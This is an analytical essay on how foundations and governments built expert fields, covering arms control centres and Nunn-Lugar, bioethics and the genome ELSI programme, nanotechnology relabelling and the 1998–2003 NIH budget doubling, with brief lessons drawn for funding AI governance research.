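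Bundy bypassed Ford's usual procedures, and in March 1973 the board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard got $3 million. MIT, Cornell, Stanford and a graduate institute in Geneva received grants at about the same time. Harvard's new centre supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and 21 research fellows in its second. It hosted more than 400 research fellows over the next quarter of a century.

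Harvard could add fellows this quickly because it already had senior people to direct them. Ford deliberately chose universities that did. At Cornell, the chemist Franklin Long, a former assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had started a Peace Studies Program in 1970, three years before Ford gave it $400,000. Ford deserves much of the credit for the fellows but less for their supervisors, who had learned the subject while advising governments in the 1950s and 1960s.

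In 1977 Ford gave the Harvard centre a further $4 million, partly for an endowment, a fund invested to provide permanent income. *A 4 Million Vote of Confidence*, an article in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, reports that Ira Jackson, an associate dean, said the centre would no longer have to do "job shop" contract studies for the government or rely on "soft" annual grants. Twenty years later the Belfer family endowed the centre again, and it took their name.

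### Carnegie and MacArthur

Two more foundations entered the field in the 1980s. The Carnegie Corporation of New York started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, the year after David Hamburg became its president. Carnegie later said the programme was meant to fill gaps in knowledge about nuclear policy and relations with the Soviet Union (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). It paid for arms control research, contacts between Americans and Soviets, and American institutions working on both. By January 2026 Carnegie had made more than 620 nuclear grants worth about $180 million, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

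The MacArthur Foundation spent much faster. Its programme on peace and security began in 1984 under Ruth Adams, who had edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In seven years she helped give $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each. Recipients ranged from Harvard to individuals such as Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst. Adams also encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to work on security. At Cornell, MacArthur supported graduate fellowships, workshops, seminars and publications for some 25 years.

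Scholars funded by foundations could publicly oppose the government, which RAND's researchers rarely could. Cornell physicists, some with MacArthur support, argued that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, would not work and would be dangerous. They helped organise a boycott, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American physics departments had pledged not to work on the project. But foundations also had preferences about what scholars studied. When two researchers asked MacArthur in 2015 to fund further work on abolishing nuclear weapons, its staff told them to study stability at low numbers of weapons instead.

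### From grants to a law

The strongest case for this spending is the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. It allowed the Pentagon to spend $500 million helping the Soviet Union transport, store and destroy its nuclear and chemical weapons, although the MacArthur Foundation puts the sum at $400 million. By Lugar's count, the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by December 2009.

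The historian Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) gathers the evidence on how the law came about. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With this money and Carnegie's, John Steinbruner of Brookings worked with Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford on "cooperative security", the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union should secure and reduce their weapons together. Carter directed the Harvard centre that Ford had paid to set up, and in 1991 he and his colleagues there wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Carnegie-funded study of how control over the Soviet arsenal might fail if the country broke apart.

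In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed. Nunn visited Moscow soon afterwards and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. He and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed an amendment that combined this help with humanitarian aid. The White House gave it little support, many in Congress saw it as a handout to the Soviet Union, and the two men withdrew it on 13 November.

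Six days later Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented his findings, then stayed behind with three of the senators' aides to draft a bill. On 21 November he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill within days, by 86 votes to 8, and President Bush signed it on 12 December. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so abruptly.

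Most of this account comes from participants. Carter and Perry described the events in a book, Nunn and Lugar in essays, and Richard Combs, one of the aides who drafted the bill, in a chapter. Carnegie has published several versions. The accounts differ on some simple facts. Some place the first meeting in Nunn's office and others in Lugar's, and one dates the Senate vote to 25 November and another to 28 November. These discrepancies matter less than the fact that nearly all these witnesses had a reason to remember the research as important.

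They also describe other causes. Nunn was worried about the weapons before he saw Carter's study, and the senators' aides were already working on a similar plan. Between late October and 15 November, four Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister of atomic energy, came to Washington to ask for help. Lugar later credited Russian warnings. One American expert told Sara Kutchesfahani, who interviewed participants for her doctoral dissertation, that nothing would have happened without the Russians. Nunn had also gained a Republican partner, which probably won some votes by itself.

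Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly more slowly. That seems right, and a delay could have done harm, because the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Carl Robichaud, who then ran Carnegie's nuclear grants, gave the foundations more credit in a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2014), now Coefficient Giving. He traced the programme largely to research and pilot projects that MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford had funded. But Scott Kohler, in a case study that Soskis quotes, called it "a gross oversimplification" to draw a straight line from the grants to the law.

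The uncertainty extends beyond this case: the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls the effect of foundation funding on policy "poorly documented and understudied". Funders have tried to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* (2022) lists the Soskis review and a full case study of philanthropy and nonproliferation by the historian Paul Rubinson.

The foundations had most clearly paid for a group of people who knew both the subject and the senators. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Nunn and Lugar already belonged to a Carnegie committee on proliferation that met regularly. By then Harvard's centre was 18 years old and Carnegie's programme was eight, and nobody could have built either in the three months between the coup and the vote.

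As with Griliches's oil wells, comparing a $5 million grant with a $500 million law overstates the return on foundation funding, because it leaves out the grants that led to nothing comparable. MacArthur alone had spent $133 million on peace and security in the seven years before.

### The funders leave

After the Cold War, foundations lost interest. Ford turned to social justice and education at home. MacArthur widened its security programme to cover migration, refugees and sustainability, and ended its institutional support for Cornell's programme. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had also paid for work on cooperative security, has since dissolved. The Hewlett Foundation opened a nuclear programme and later closed it.

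Ford had foreseen that universities might lose interest too. In 1978 it gave Cornell $500,000 towards an endowment for the Peace Studies Program, on condition that Cornell add $250,000 and pay the programme $30,000 a year, rising over time. At a 5% return, the $750,000 endowment would yield $37,500 a year. With Cornell's payment, the programme would have $67,500 a year, not far below the $80,000 a year of Ford's first grant. By the programme's account, Cornell never made the yearly payments. In 1983 a Cornell vice-president warned in a memorandum that the university might be "delinquent", but later attempts to recover the money failed. Ford, whose own priorities had changed, seems not to have enforced the agreement.

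MacArthur tried something similar in 2002. It offered to fund university posts for scientists who would work on security policy if the universities agreed to keep funding the posts afterwards. Cornell created a new post, but many other universities used the money for posts they already had. In those cases the employer did the relabelling instead of the researcher.

Government funding was no steadier. The Pentagon's Minerva programme for university social science, which began in 2008, spent $15 million to $20 million in a typical year until the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

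MacArthur remained one of the two largest private funders of nuclear work, and from 2015 it concentrated on its Big Bet. It wanted countries to stop making the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate their existing stocks, with a negotiated agreement by 2030. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation commissioned by MacArthur, counted 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. Grantees had contributed to decisions such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina, and had kept some diplomatic channels open. But the evaluators found no evidence that the system of nuclear treaties was becoming stable enough for the long-term goals. They attributed much of this to partisanship in Congress and the Trump administration's distrust of international agreements.

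In mid-2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a last round of about $30 million in grants. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Strategy* page confirms that it had made its final grants by May 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports the foundation's claim that it helped train hundreds of emerging leaders, some of whom contributed to the Iran nuclear deal.

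The evaluation's main test was probably the wrong way to judge research capacity. Researchers cannot make hostile governments sign a treaty. Carter's group was useful in 1991 because a failed coup, which had nothing to do with any grant, suddenly made senators want answers. A funder who counts only treaties will give experts no credit for being ready for the next such opportunity.

### Losing posts and replacing people

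Alexandra Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Several of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders. Longview Philanthropy, a newer grant-maker, planned to spend about $10 million a year through a programme that Robichaud had left Carnegie to help run. Toma therefore expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023, but she still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

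Both could be true. A field's total income can nearly recover while particular institutes lose their staff, because a new funder chooses its own grantees. Toma, who had spent more than 15 years in philanthropy and was urging others to give, was forecasting departures, not counting people who had already left. She conceded that some of the losses might be healthy, since a sole funder can keep a weak organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years.

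Some money has come back. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a joint fund with Longview and other donors, worth up to $10.2 million, because support for research and new experts had "dwindled in recent years". The first call drew nearly 500 applications for 12 grants totalling $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Only about 2.4% of applications succeeded, so many people wanted to do the work, though the applications came from all over the world and many may not have been from specialists. On the same day Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants, including eight grants that were its share of the joint awards. Counting the overlap once, the total is about $10.7 million, less than MacArthur used to give in an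 average year. Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today's Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a second call, open until May 2026, that offered between $50,000 and $1 million per project.

Most of the awards pay for projects, such as wargames, models of the effects of nuclear war and an estimate of China's stocks of weapons material. A few pay for training, though trainees will still need jobs afterwards. Carnegie gave $320,000 to the Scoville Peace Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in security policy, and $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology for a course on AI and nuclear policy. The institute was recruiting the 2027 class in December 2026, according to its *Call for Applications* (2026).

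When a grant ends, tenured professors keep their jobs, while research fellows and think tank staff often do not. Cuts therefore probably fall hardest on the young, and the field ages. In an imaginary field of 120 experts who each work for 30 years, four retire and four join every year. If funders stop paying for new posts for ten years, the field shrinks to 80 people, all with at least ten years' experience. If the money then returns and the field hires eight people a year, twice the old rate, it has 120 experts again after ten years, but 80 of them have less than ten years' experience and the other 40 are within ten years of retirement. Spending more in that second decade would add more beginners, but it could add mid-career people only if they came from other fields, as RAND's recruits did in 1946.

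## 1969 to 2005: bioethics and nanotechnology, two young fields that received new money

Foundations also paid for the first years of bioethics. The main ones had stopped funding it by the end of the 1980s, but the field kept growing. Bioethics is probably the closest precedent for AI governance research, because funders were paying scholars, most of them neither doctors nor biologists, to work out how society should govern technologies such as ventilators, dialysis machines and heart transplants.

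### Two centres and how they hired

The Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, began in 1969 on the second floor of the philosopher Daniel Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. In an anniversary essay for the center, Callahan recalls that neither he nor his co-founder, the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, had ever run an organisation or raised money. Their early funders included John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. They spent the early years raising money, choosing topics and looking for interested people around the country (Callahan, 2012, *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics*). They had expected a staff of four or five at most, but by the end of the 1970s they had 15 and a budget of nearly $1 million a year.

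The Hastings Center took few long-term trainees for its size. Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* (2019) mentions four young scholars who came in 1979 on year-long NEH fellowships, about one for every four staff members. GovAI's fellowships in 2025 were much shorter, but it had roughly one fellow per researcher at any given time. Hastings taught many more people in summer workshops.

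The second centre grew faster. In October 1971 the Kennedy family's foundation announced $1.35 million for an institute at Georgetown University in Washington. Six months later five ethicists were working there in rented rooms, according to Sargent Shriver's progress letter for the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation (1972). He wanted four more senior scholars at $25,000 a year each, roughly $200,000 in today's prices. Four of the first five were Roman Catholics. According to a postscript, the foundation had wanted more Protestant and Jewish scholars, but "we had to start up", so it turned to people it could contact.

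Muehlhauser reports that the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Some of them may not have been bioethicists, since Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics* describes separate divisions for population research and reproductive biology. The institute also built resources for other people to use. Writing on bioethics was scattered across philosophy, theology, law and medicine and hard to find, so the staff set up a library in 1973 and compiled a bibliography. They also started a yearly course in 1975 and produced an encyclopedia. Even so, the institute's finances were shaky until the 1980s.

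### How long influence took

In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one. Hospital ethics committees spread later and more suddenly. In 1983, 4.3% of a sample of larger hospitals had one. A presidential commission then published a model law for creating them, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. The two hospital surveys may not be strictly comparable, but the increase was clearly large. In 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent.

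Bioethicists supplied much of the content for the new national principles and medical school courses. Congress created a commission on research with human subjects in 1974, and Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute wrote its Belmont Report, published in 1979, while also writing a textbook with his colleague James Childress. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, the book had few competitors because there had been no market for such textbooks. The funders waited about ten years for national principles and about fifteen for medical schools to need many teachers. A philosopher who spent 1984 at Hastings remembers that an affiliation with the Center was enough to bring job offers from medical schools.

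Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on all this from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His explanation for why so little money had such a large effect comes largely from the historian Robert Baker. The American Medical Association had for decades left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so when scandals and new machines forced decisions, courts and officials had nobody in the profession to ask. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies had kept their authority over ethics and settled matters such as euthanasia and the rationing of dialysis with their governments, with little involvement from bioethicists.

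The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think it highly likely that American bioethics would have been "stillborn" without the grants. Muehlhauser says only that it would have grown much more slowly. Baker's comparison suggests that the same grants would have produced much less influence in Europe.

It also helps explain why the field survived after the foundations left. Callahan complained that none of the large national foundations that had supported Hastings regularly made bioethics grants after the 1980s. By then medical schools needed people to teach courses and hospitals needed people to serve on committees, whereas no comparable rule required anyone to employ an arms control expert.

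### A fixed share of the genome budget

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had just become head of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence all human DNA. When a reporter asked him about the project's ethics, he announced on the spot that some of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. This led to the programme on ethical, legal and social implications, usually called ELSI.

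The programme got 3% of the NIH genome budget at first and 5% from 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The programme received $1.57 million in 1990, had spent more than $58 million by the end of 1999, and received $23 million in 2021. The Department of Energy, the NIH's partner in the project, added 3% of its own genome budget, or $18.2 million by 1999, but later closed its programme. The early funders of bioethics had spent something like $30 million to $60 million in 1999 prices, so the genome programme's first decade cost about as much as founding the whole field.

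The programme paid for research on privacy, unfair treatment by insurers and employers, consent, and the history of eugenics. By September 1991 it had funded 25 grants and ten conferences. According to Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, one of its methods worked particularly well. Staff chose an urgent question, funded several teams to study it, and had the teams meet regularly. In 1991 they did this for cystic fibrosis, funding seven studies of whether to offer tests to people who might carry the gene. In 1997 an NIH conference used the results to write recommendations, which two professional bodies turned into guidelines for doctors. From 2004 the programme also funded larger centres, partly to train new researchers. Training took about 18% of its budget in 2020.

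The field grew quickly. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) notes that the NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. Canada, South Korea and several European countries started similar programmes, and researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books. Some of this growth must have come from bioethicists leaving other subjects. The geneticist Eric Lander was asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, and replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics".

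### Scholars or policy?

Many scientists thought the money was wasted. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Engineers, clinicians and activists wanted results, and complained that the programme looked like welfare for underemployed philosophers, recalls Juengst (1996), a philosopher and the programme's first head, in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*. Its grantees tended to write books that gave their personal views and rarely ended in policy recommendations.

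The programme also had a working group of outside experts, meant to develop policy. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and the group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned a review, which concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and the remaining members resigned too. Some people thought the review was a way to get rid of an awkward committee. Andrews, who was hardly neutral, later said she had heard Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Science* also quoted Watson on what the programme had achieved: "It kept us from being attacked", a remark repeated in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

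Juengst replied to the critics that the programme worked as an "un-commission". A government commission dissolves after writing its report, but a community of people who know genetics and its social history can respond to questions nobody had foreseen. Boyer and McEwen, who also ran the programme, add that the work critics called speculative often proved the most influential. For example, early studies of genetic discrimination helped lead to a law against it in 2008, 18 years after the programme began.

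These defences come from people with a stake in the programme. Dolan and colleagues, who work at a centre it funds, are more critical, and their proposal seems the most useful. They want funders to decide in advance whose job it is to turn research into policy, though they don't think funders should demand that every project change policy. Gene patents show how this can work. The working group and the grants programme made little progress on them for years. Then a separate government advisory committee used ELSI research in a report, which became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended the patenting of natural human genes.

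The type of grant also affected who joined the field. A 2000 review found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses in the portfolio, and suggested that the R01, the NIH's standard grant to an independent scientist, might be the reason. Juengst describes how awkwardly humanities work fitted an NIH application. The programme also could not sensibly fund research on whether the genome project should go ahead. An institute that studies AI with an AI company's money would face a similar limit.

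### Nanotechnology and relabelling

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed building tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms together with great precision and so make almost anything the laws of nature allow. He and a small group of supporters promoted this idea, molecular nanotechnology, for well over a decade. Public money arrived with the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed an Act that allocated another $3.7 billion. (Muehlhauser dates the initiative itself to 2003, which is the year of the Act.)

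None of the $3.7 billion was reserved for assemblers. The journalist Ed Regis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that most of it went to projects using variations on conventional chemistry to make new materials, such as stronger or more flame-resistant ones. Two days before Bush signed the bill, a chemistry journal published an exchange in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told Drexler that assemblers were impossible.

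Muehlhauser suspects that Drexler's supporters made this outcome more likely by courting the public before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive about chemistry, but he is very unsure. The assemblers may not be feasible, in which case paying chemists instead was a sensible use of public money. It was still a poor result for anyone who had hoped that funding "nanotechnology" would build up Drexler's field.

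Relabelling is common when a field has a new name, a lot of money and a large established profession working on similar problems, as nanotechnology did. Regis's account does not show how many of the chemists took up new problems because of the initiative, and how many relabelled work they would have done anyway, such as a coating they would have made on an ordinary materials grant.

A funder could look for relabelling by counting old work along with new. Suppose that, after a new programme starts, a group of laboratories publishes 300 nanotechnology papers a year instead of 100, while its papers under older headings fall from 500 to 350. Total output has risen only from 600 to 650, so at most 50 of the 200 extra nanotechnology papers are additional work. The other 150 might be relabelled, or the researchers might have changed subject. To find out, someone has to read a sample and check whether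 the questions and methods changed along with the keywords.

That check takes years, but before making a grant, a funder can ask applicants what they would stop doing if they got the money. Myers found that scientists need substantial funding to shift their research even slightly, which suggests that funders should be suspicious of anyone who offers to switch fields for little money. In AI governance, a funder might hear from many experts in privacy or competition law whose proposals closely resemble their last three papers. Some of that work may be what the field needs, but the funder should know that it is buying existing expertise and not adding to it.

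### What Muehlhauser's review can support

Muehlhauser wrote up eight cases.

| Case | Main sources of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations, NEH | Took over much of American medical ethics |
| Cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of revival) | A few philanthropists | Stayed tiny |
| Molecular nanotechnology | A few philanthropists | Sidelined |
| Neoliberalism | Big business and wealthy individuals | Dominant in US and British economic policy by 1980 |
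| Conservative legal movement | Foundations and companies | Early failures, then great influence |
| American geriatrics | Hartford Foundation, government | Steady growth |
| American environmentalism | Many small donors, some foundations | Very rapid growth in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Animal advocacy | Mostly small donors | New laws and company pledges |

He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other seven cases much more quickly. He planned to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book, by the political scientist Steven Teles. He warns that his impressions of these seven cases are more likely to be mistaken than his account of bioethics.

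Several of the cases do support his finding that the obvious methods often work. The law professor Henry Manne ran seminars that taught economics to judges, and 40% of American federal judges had attended one by 1990. Of 33 economics students who took law degrees on Manne's fellowships, 16 found academic posts. The Hartford Foundation paid for centres, doctorates and research in geriatrics, and worked with its grantees to get questions on it into medical licensing exams.

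But the list includes few failures, and several of the eight are advocacy movements, which can grow by winning supporters and do not need doctoral supervisors. Neoliberalism's policies also benefited the people who could best afford to fund it, an advantage few research fields share.

The conservative legal movement is the best evidence on how to spend money, because its funders tried two approaches. In the 1970s they put millions of dollars into regional law firms, which depended on local businessmen and dropped their principles when those businessmen's interests required it. In 1980 one of the foundations commissioned a report, which criticised almost all of this. Funders then moved their money to groups organised around issues and ideas, and two of the new firms won important Supreme Court cases.

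The review contains less evidence on speed. The Hartford Foundation took about thirty years to spend $451 million on geriatrics, and Muehlhauser found it hard to judge how efficiently it had spent the money.

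## 1998 to 2003: the doubling of the NIH budget and where the money went

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress increased the NIH's annual budget by an amount about thirty times as large as the Hartford Foundation's total spending on geriatrics over three decades. Biomedical research was already a large profession with good records. Economists can therefore count the grants that followed and compare them with the cost of researchers' time and equipment, which nobody can do for the early years of bioethics.

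The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, such as the National Cancer Institute, and most of its grant money goes to universities. Its standard grant is the R01. The applicant, usually an assistant professor or someone more senior, chooses the subject, and a panel of experts in the field scores the application. The institute responsible for the relevant disease then funds the best applications until its money for the year runs out. The grant supports a laboratory in which postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work. Most academic biologists cannot run a laboratory without an R01, and many universities expect scientists to renew one before getting tenure.

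The NIH used its growing budget to fund more applications, make each grant larger, and invite applications on topics it chose.

### What the supporters promised

In 1997 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to endorse doubling the NIH's budget in five years, according to *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*, a master's thesis at MIT (Gomez Diaz, 2012). Freeman and Van Reenen give a slightly different account, in which the coalition in Congress would have taken ten years and the Clinton administration chose the faster pace. The Bush administration completed the doubling in 2003.

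Universities, scientific societies and patient groups campaigned for the money. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, describes how advocates tested their messages in polls, placed them in opinion articles across the country and recruited leading scientists to help. The advocates promised drugs and devices that would reduce the economic losses from disease, and faster growth for the life science industry. Both arguments suited a Congress worried about health care costs and foreign competition. The scientists were less interested in applications. In 1993 Harold Varmus, who later ran the NIH and oversaw the doubling, wrote with two colleagues in *Science* that NIH research need not aim at practical uses, because companies had shown they could develop the results.

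Freeman and Van Reenen object to doubling yearly spending as a goal. A country benefits from the number of scientists it can keep at work, and a sudden rise in spending is a poor way to increase that number. The yearly budget cycle made matters worse because, as Sampat notes, it put officials under pressure to spend the money quickly.

### More grants and larger grants

The NIH budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, or about 15% a year. Adjusted for consumer prices, it grew 76%, nearly twice the 40% real growth of the whole previous decade. It grew 66% when adjusted by the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the US Commerce Department compiles for the NIH to track the prices of what laboratories buy, including people's time, supplies and equipment (Congressional Research Service's *Brief History of NIH Funding* (2013)).

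Cash spending grew by a factor of 1.99, and by a factor of 1.66 after adjusting for research prices, which implies that research prices rose about 20% in five years (1.99 / 1.66 = 1.20). The same calculation gives 13% for consumer prices.

According to Freeman and Van Reenen's tables, the NIH made 3,476 new R01 awards in 1997, averaging $217,348, and 4,526 in 2003, averaging $345,426. The number of awards rose 30% and their average size rose 59%, so their total value roughly doubled, from $756 million to $1,563 million. Because the two growth factors multiply, I used logarithms to separate their contributions. The number of awards accounts for about 36% of the growth (ln 1.30 / ln 2.07) and their size for the other 64%.

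Grant size grew more than the number of grants because the NIH was trying to hold its success rate steady. It considers roughly a quarter of applications about the right share to fund, given their quality. The money doubled, but the number of new R01 applications rose by only 26%, from 14,814 to 18,738, so most of the increase had to go into larger grants. If the average grant had stayed at its 1997 size, the same $1,563 million would have paid for about 7,200 new grants, or 38% of all applications. If grants had grown only in line with research prices, it would have paid for about 5,800, or 31%. The NIH could have done either, but only by funding applications that its panels ranked lower.

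New R01 awards are the most lopsided case. The table compares them with three broader or related counts, two from Freeman and Van Reenen and one from *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* (Lauer, Wang and Roychowdhury, 2023), a study by NIH staff. For periods that begin in 1997, the last column assumes that research prices rose at the same rate in the first year as in the next five.

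| Grants counted | Period | Number | Average size in cash | Average size after research inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New R01 awards | 1997 to 2003 | +30% | +59% | about +28% |
| R01 continuation grants | 1997 to 2003 | +9% | +36% | about +10% |
| All research grants | 1998 to 2003 | +37% | +38% | about +15% |
| All R01-type grants (Lauer and colleagues) | 1998 to 2003 | +40% | about +36% | +13% |

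The last two counts are several times larger than the first two, presumably because they include continuing grants, whose size the NIH had set in earlier years. They are a better measure of what the budget was paying for by 2003, but new awards better reflect the choices the NIH was making at the time. Across all research grants, growth in number and growth in size contributed about equally to the increase in spending in cash terms, but after adjusting for research inflation, growth in number contributed more than twice as much.

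The number of scientists with an R01 grew more slowly than the number of R01s, because the share of investigators who held more than one rose from 22% to 29% between the start and the end of the doubling. Most of the new money also went to scientists the NIH had funded before. Their R01-type awards rose 20%, from 4,782 to 5,730, while awards to first-time applicants rose 11%, from 1,545 to 1,720.

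### What a larger grant pays for

A grant can be 59% larger without research being 59% more expensive, because a laboratory with more money can do more. Lauer and colleagues compare this to a car rental firm that buys ten mid-size cars one year and ten luxury cars the next. The firm spends more even though the price of each model stays the same. A grant can grow because of general inflation, because research costs are rising faster than other prices, or because the agency has decided to fund more expensive research.

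The mix of grants the NIH funded changed moderately. Among R01-type grants, the number costing more than $5 million a year in 2021 prices rose from 23 to 69, and the share that involved only human subjects, who are costly to study, rose from 26% to 29%. Across all research project grants, the share awarded in response to an NIH invitation rose from about 18% to 27%, and the number of cooperative agreements more than doubled. Most grants in 2003 were still ordinary R01s on topics the applicants had chosen.

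Lauer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted a grant's cost from its type, its use of people or animals, the kind of institution and whether the NIH had invited it. Adding the year improved the predictions only slightly, and they conclude that changes in the mix of grants largely explain the changes in real cost. But the model cannot show whether the doubling pushed up the price of research, because it covers 1998 to 2021 and uses costs already adjusted for research inflation.

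A grant can also grow because a university moves a cost onto it. The economist Paula Stephan describes this in *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012), in a passage that The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* reproduces. Universities hired more scientists on "soft money" (salaries that researchers have to raise from grants), and professors charged a larger share of their pay to the NIH. Graduate students' tuition, which also comes out of grants, was rising.

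If a university raises the share of a professor's $150,000 salary charged to a grant from 30% to 60%, the grant grows by $45,000. The professor's pay has not changed, so a price index will not capture the increase, and it will look like real growth in research. It is real growth if the professor now spends twice as much time in the laboratory and less time teaching. If the professor divides the week as before, the university has saved $45,000 and the amount of research is the same. Stephan does not estimate how much of the growth in grants only replaced university spending on salaries, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it without the universities' own accounts.

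Universities were spending heavily themselves, so they did not simply keep such savings. They built laboratories, expecting to win NIH grants to run them. Stephan reports that some saw a chance to move up into a new "league" and paid for the expansion with gifts, state money and debt. The economist Adam Jaffe, in *Double research funding?*, calls this expansion the natural response to a growing budget.

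The NIH pays part of the cost of buildings and administration through overhead, which it adds to the direct costs of each project. Overhead made up 32% of the average R01-type grant in both 1998 and 2003, although the amount rose from about $170,000 to $190,000 in 2021 prices. But overhead rarely covers the full cost of running a laboratory, and a university that has borrowed to build one needs the grants to continue.

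Rapid growth also causes disruption. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these adjustment costs rise faster than the growth that causes them, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. In the common version of this model, disruption rises with the square of the growth. Opening ten laboratories in one year then causes 10², or 100, units of disruption, while opening two a year for five years causes 5 × 2², or 20. They cite studies that found large adjustment costs in other research spending but did not measure them at the NIH. A price index would not record these costs, because a postdoc who waits six months for a bench draws the same salary as one who starts work at once.

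### Goolsbee's evidence on scientists' pay

Goolsbee's 1998 study is the usual source for the claim that research money goes into higher pay, but it came out as the doubling was beginning and does not cover it. Goolsbee used the Current Population Survey, a regular US government survey of households, to compare the wages of scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending between 1968 and 1994.

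The main evidence comes from defence. Between 1980 and 1984, during President Reagan's military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If spending on physicists rose by the same 11%, a little over half of the extra money went into higher pay, which would put the supply elasticity at about 0.7. The share may have been higher, because private firms also employ physicists and their spending may not have risen as fast.

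The pattern across professions makes the result more convincing. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work mattered to the Pentagon. It did not rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). If a general boom had caused the pay rises, it would probably have reached civil engineers too.

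Romer shares Goolsbee's worry but considers several defenses of the spending. One is that research also needs equipment, which manufacturers can supply in larger quantities, so some of the money must buy more research even if the number of scientists is fixed. Romer responds that equipment took only 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s, and that a government wanting more equipment could pay for it directly at much less cost. Another defense is that the government may move scientists to more valuable projects even if it cannot create more of them. Romer thinks few supporters of subsidies to firms would claim that the government picks projects better than the market does. This defense is stronger for the NIH, which pays for basic research that companies have little reason to do.

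The last reply is that higher pay eventually attracts more people into science. Goolsbee accepts this, but considers raising everybody's salary a roundabout way to do it. The size of the effect depends on where recruits can come from. When federal research spending surged after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Freeman and Van Reenen point out, American science drew mostly on Americans, and salaries rose a great deal before more students arrived. By the late 1990s laboratories could hire from the whole world, and much of the growth in postdocs during the doubling came from abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore expect a modern increase to add more people and raise wages less. Goolsbee's best evidence comes from defence research, where the supply of people was unusually tight because laboratories and contractors often hire only American citizens for critical work.

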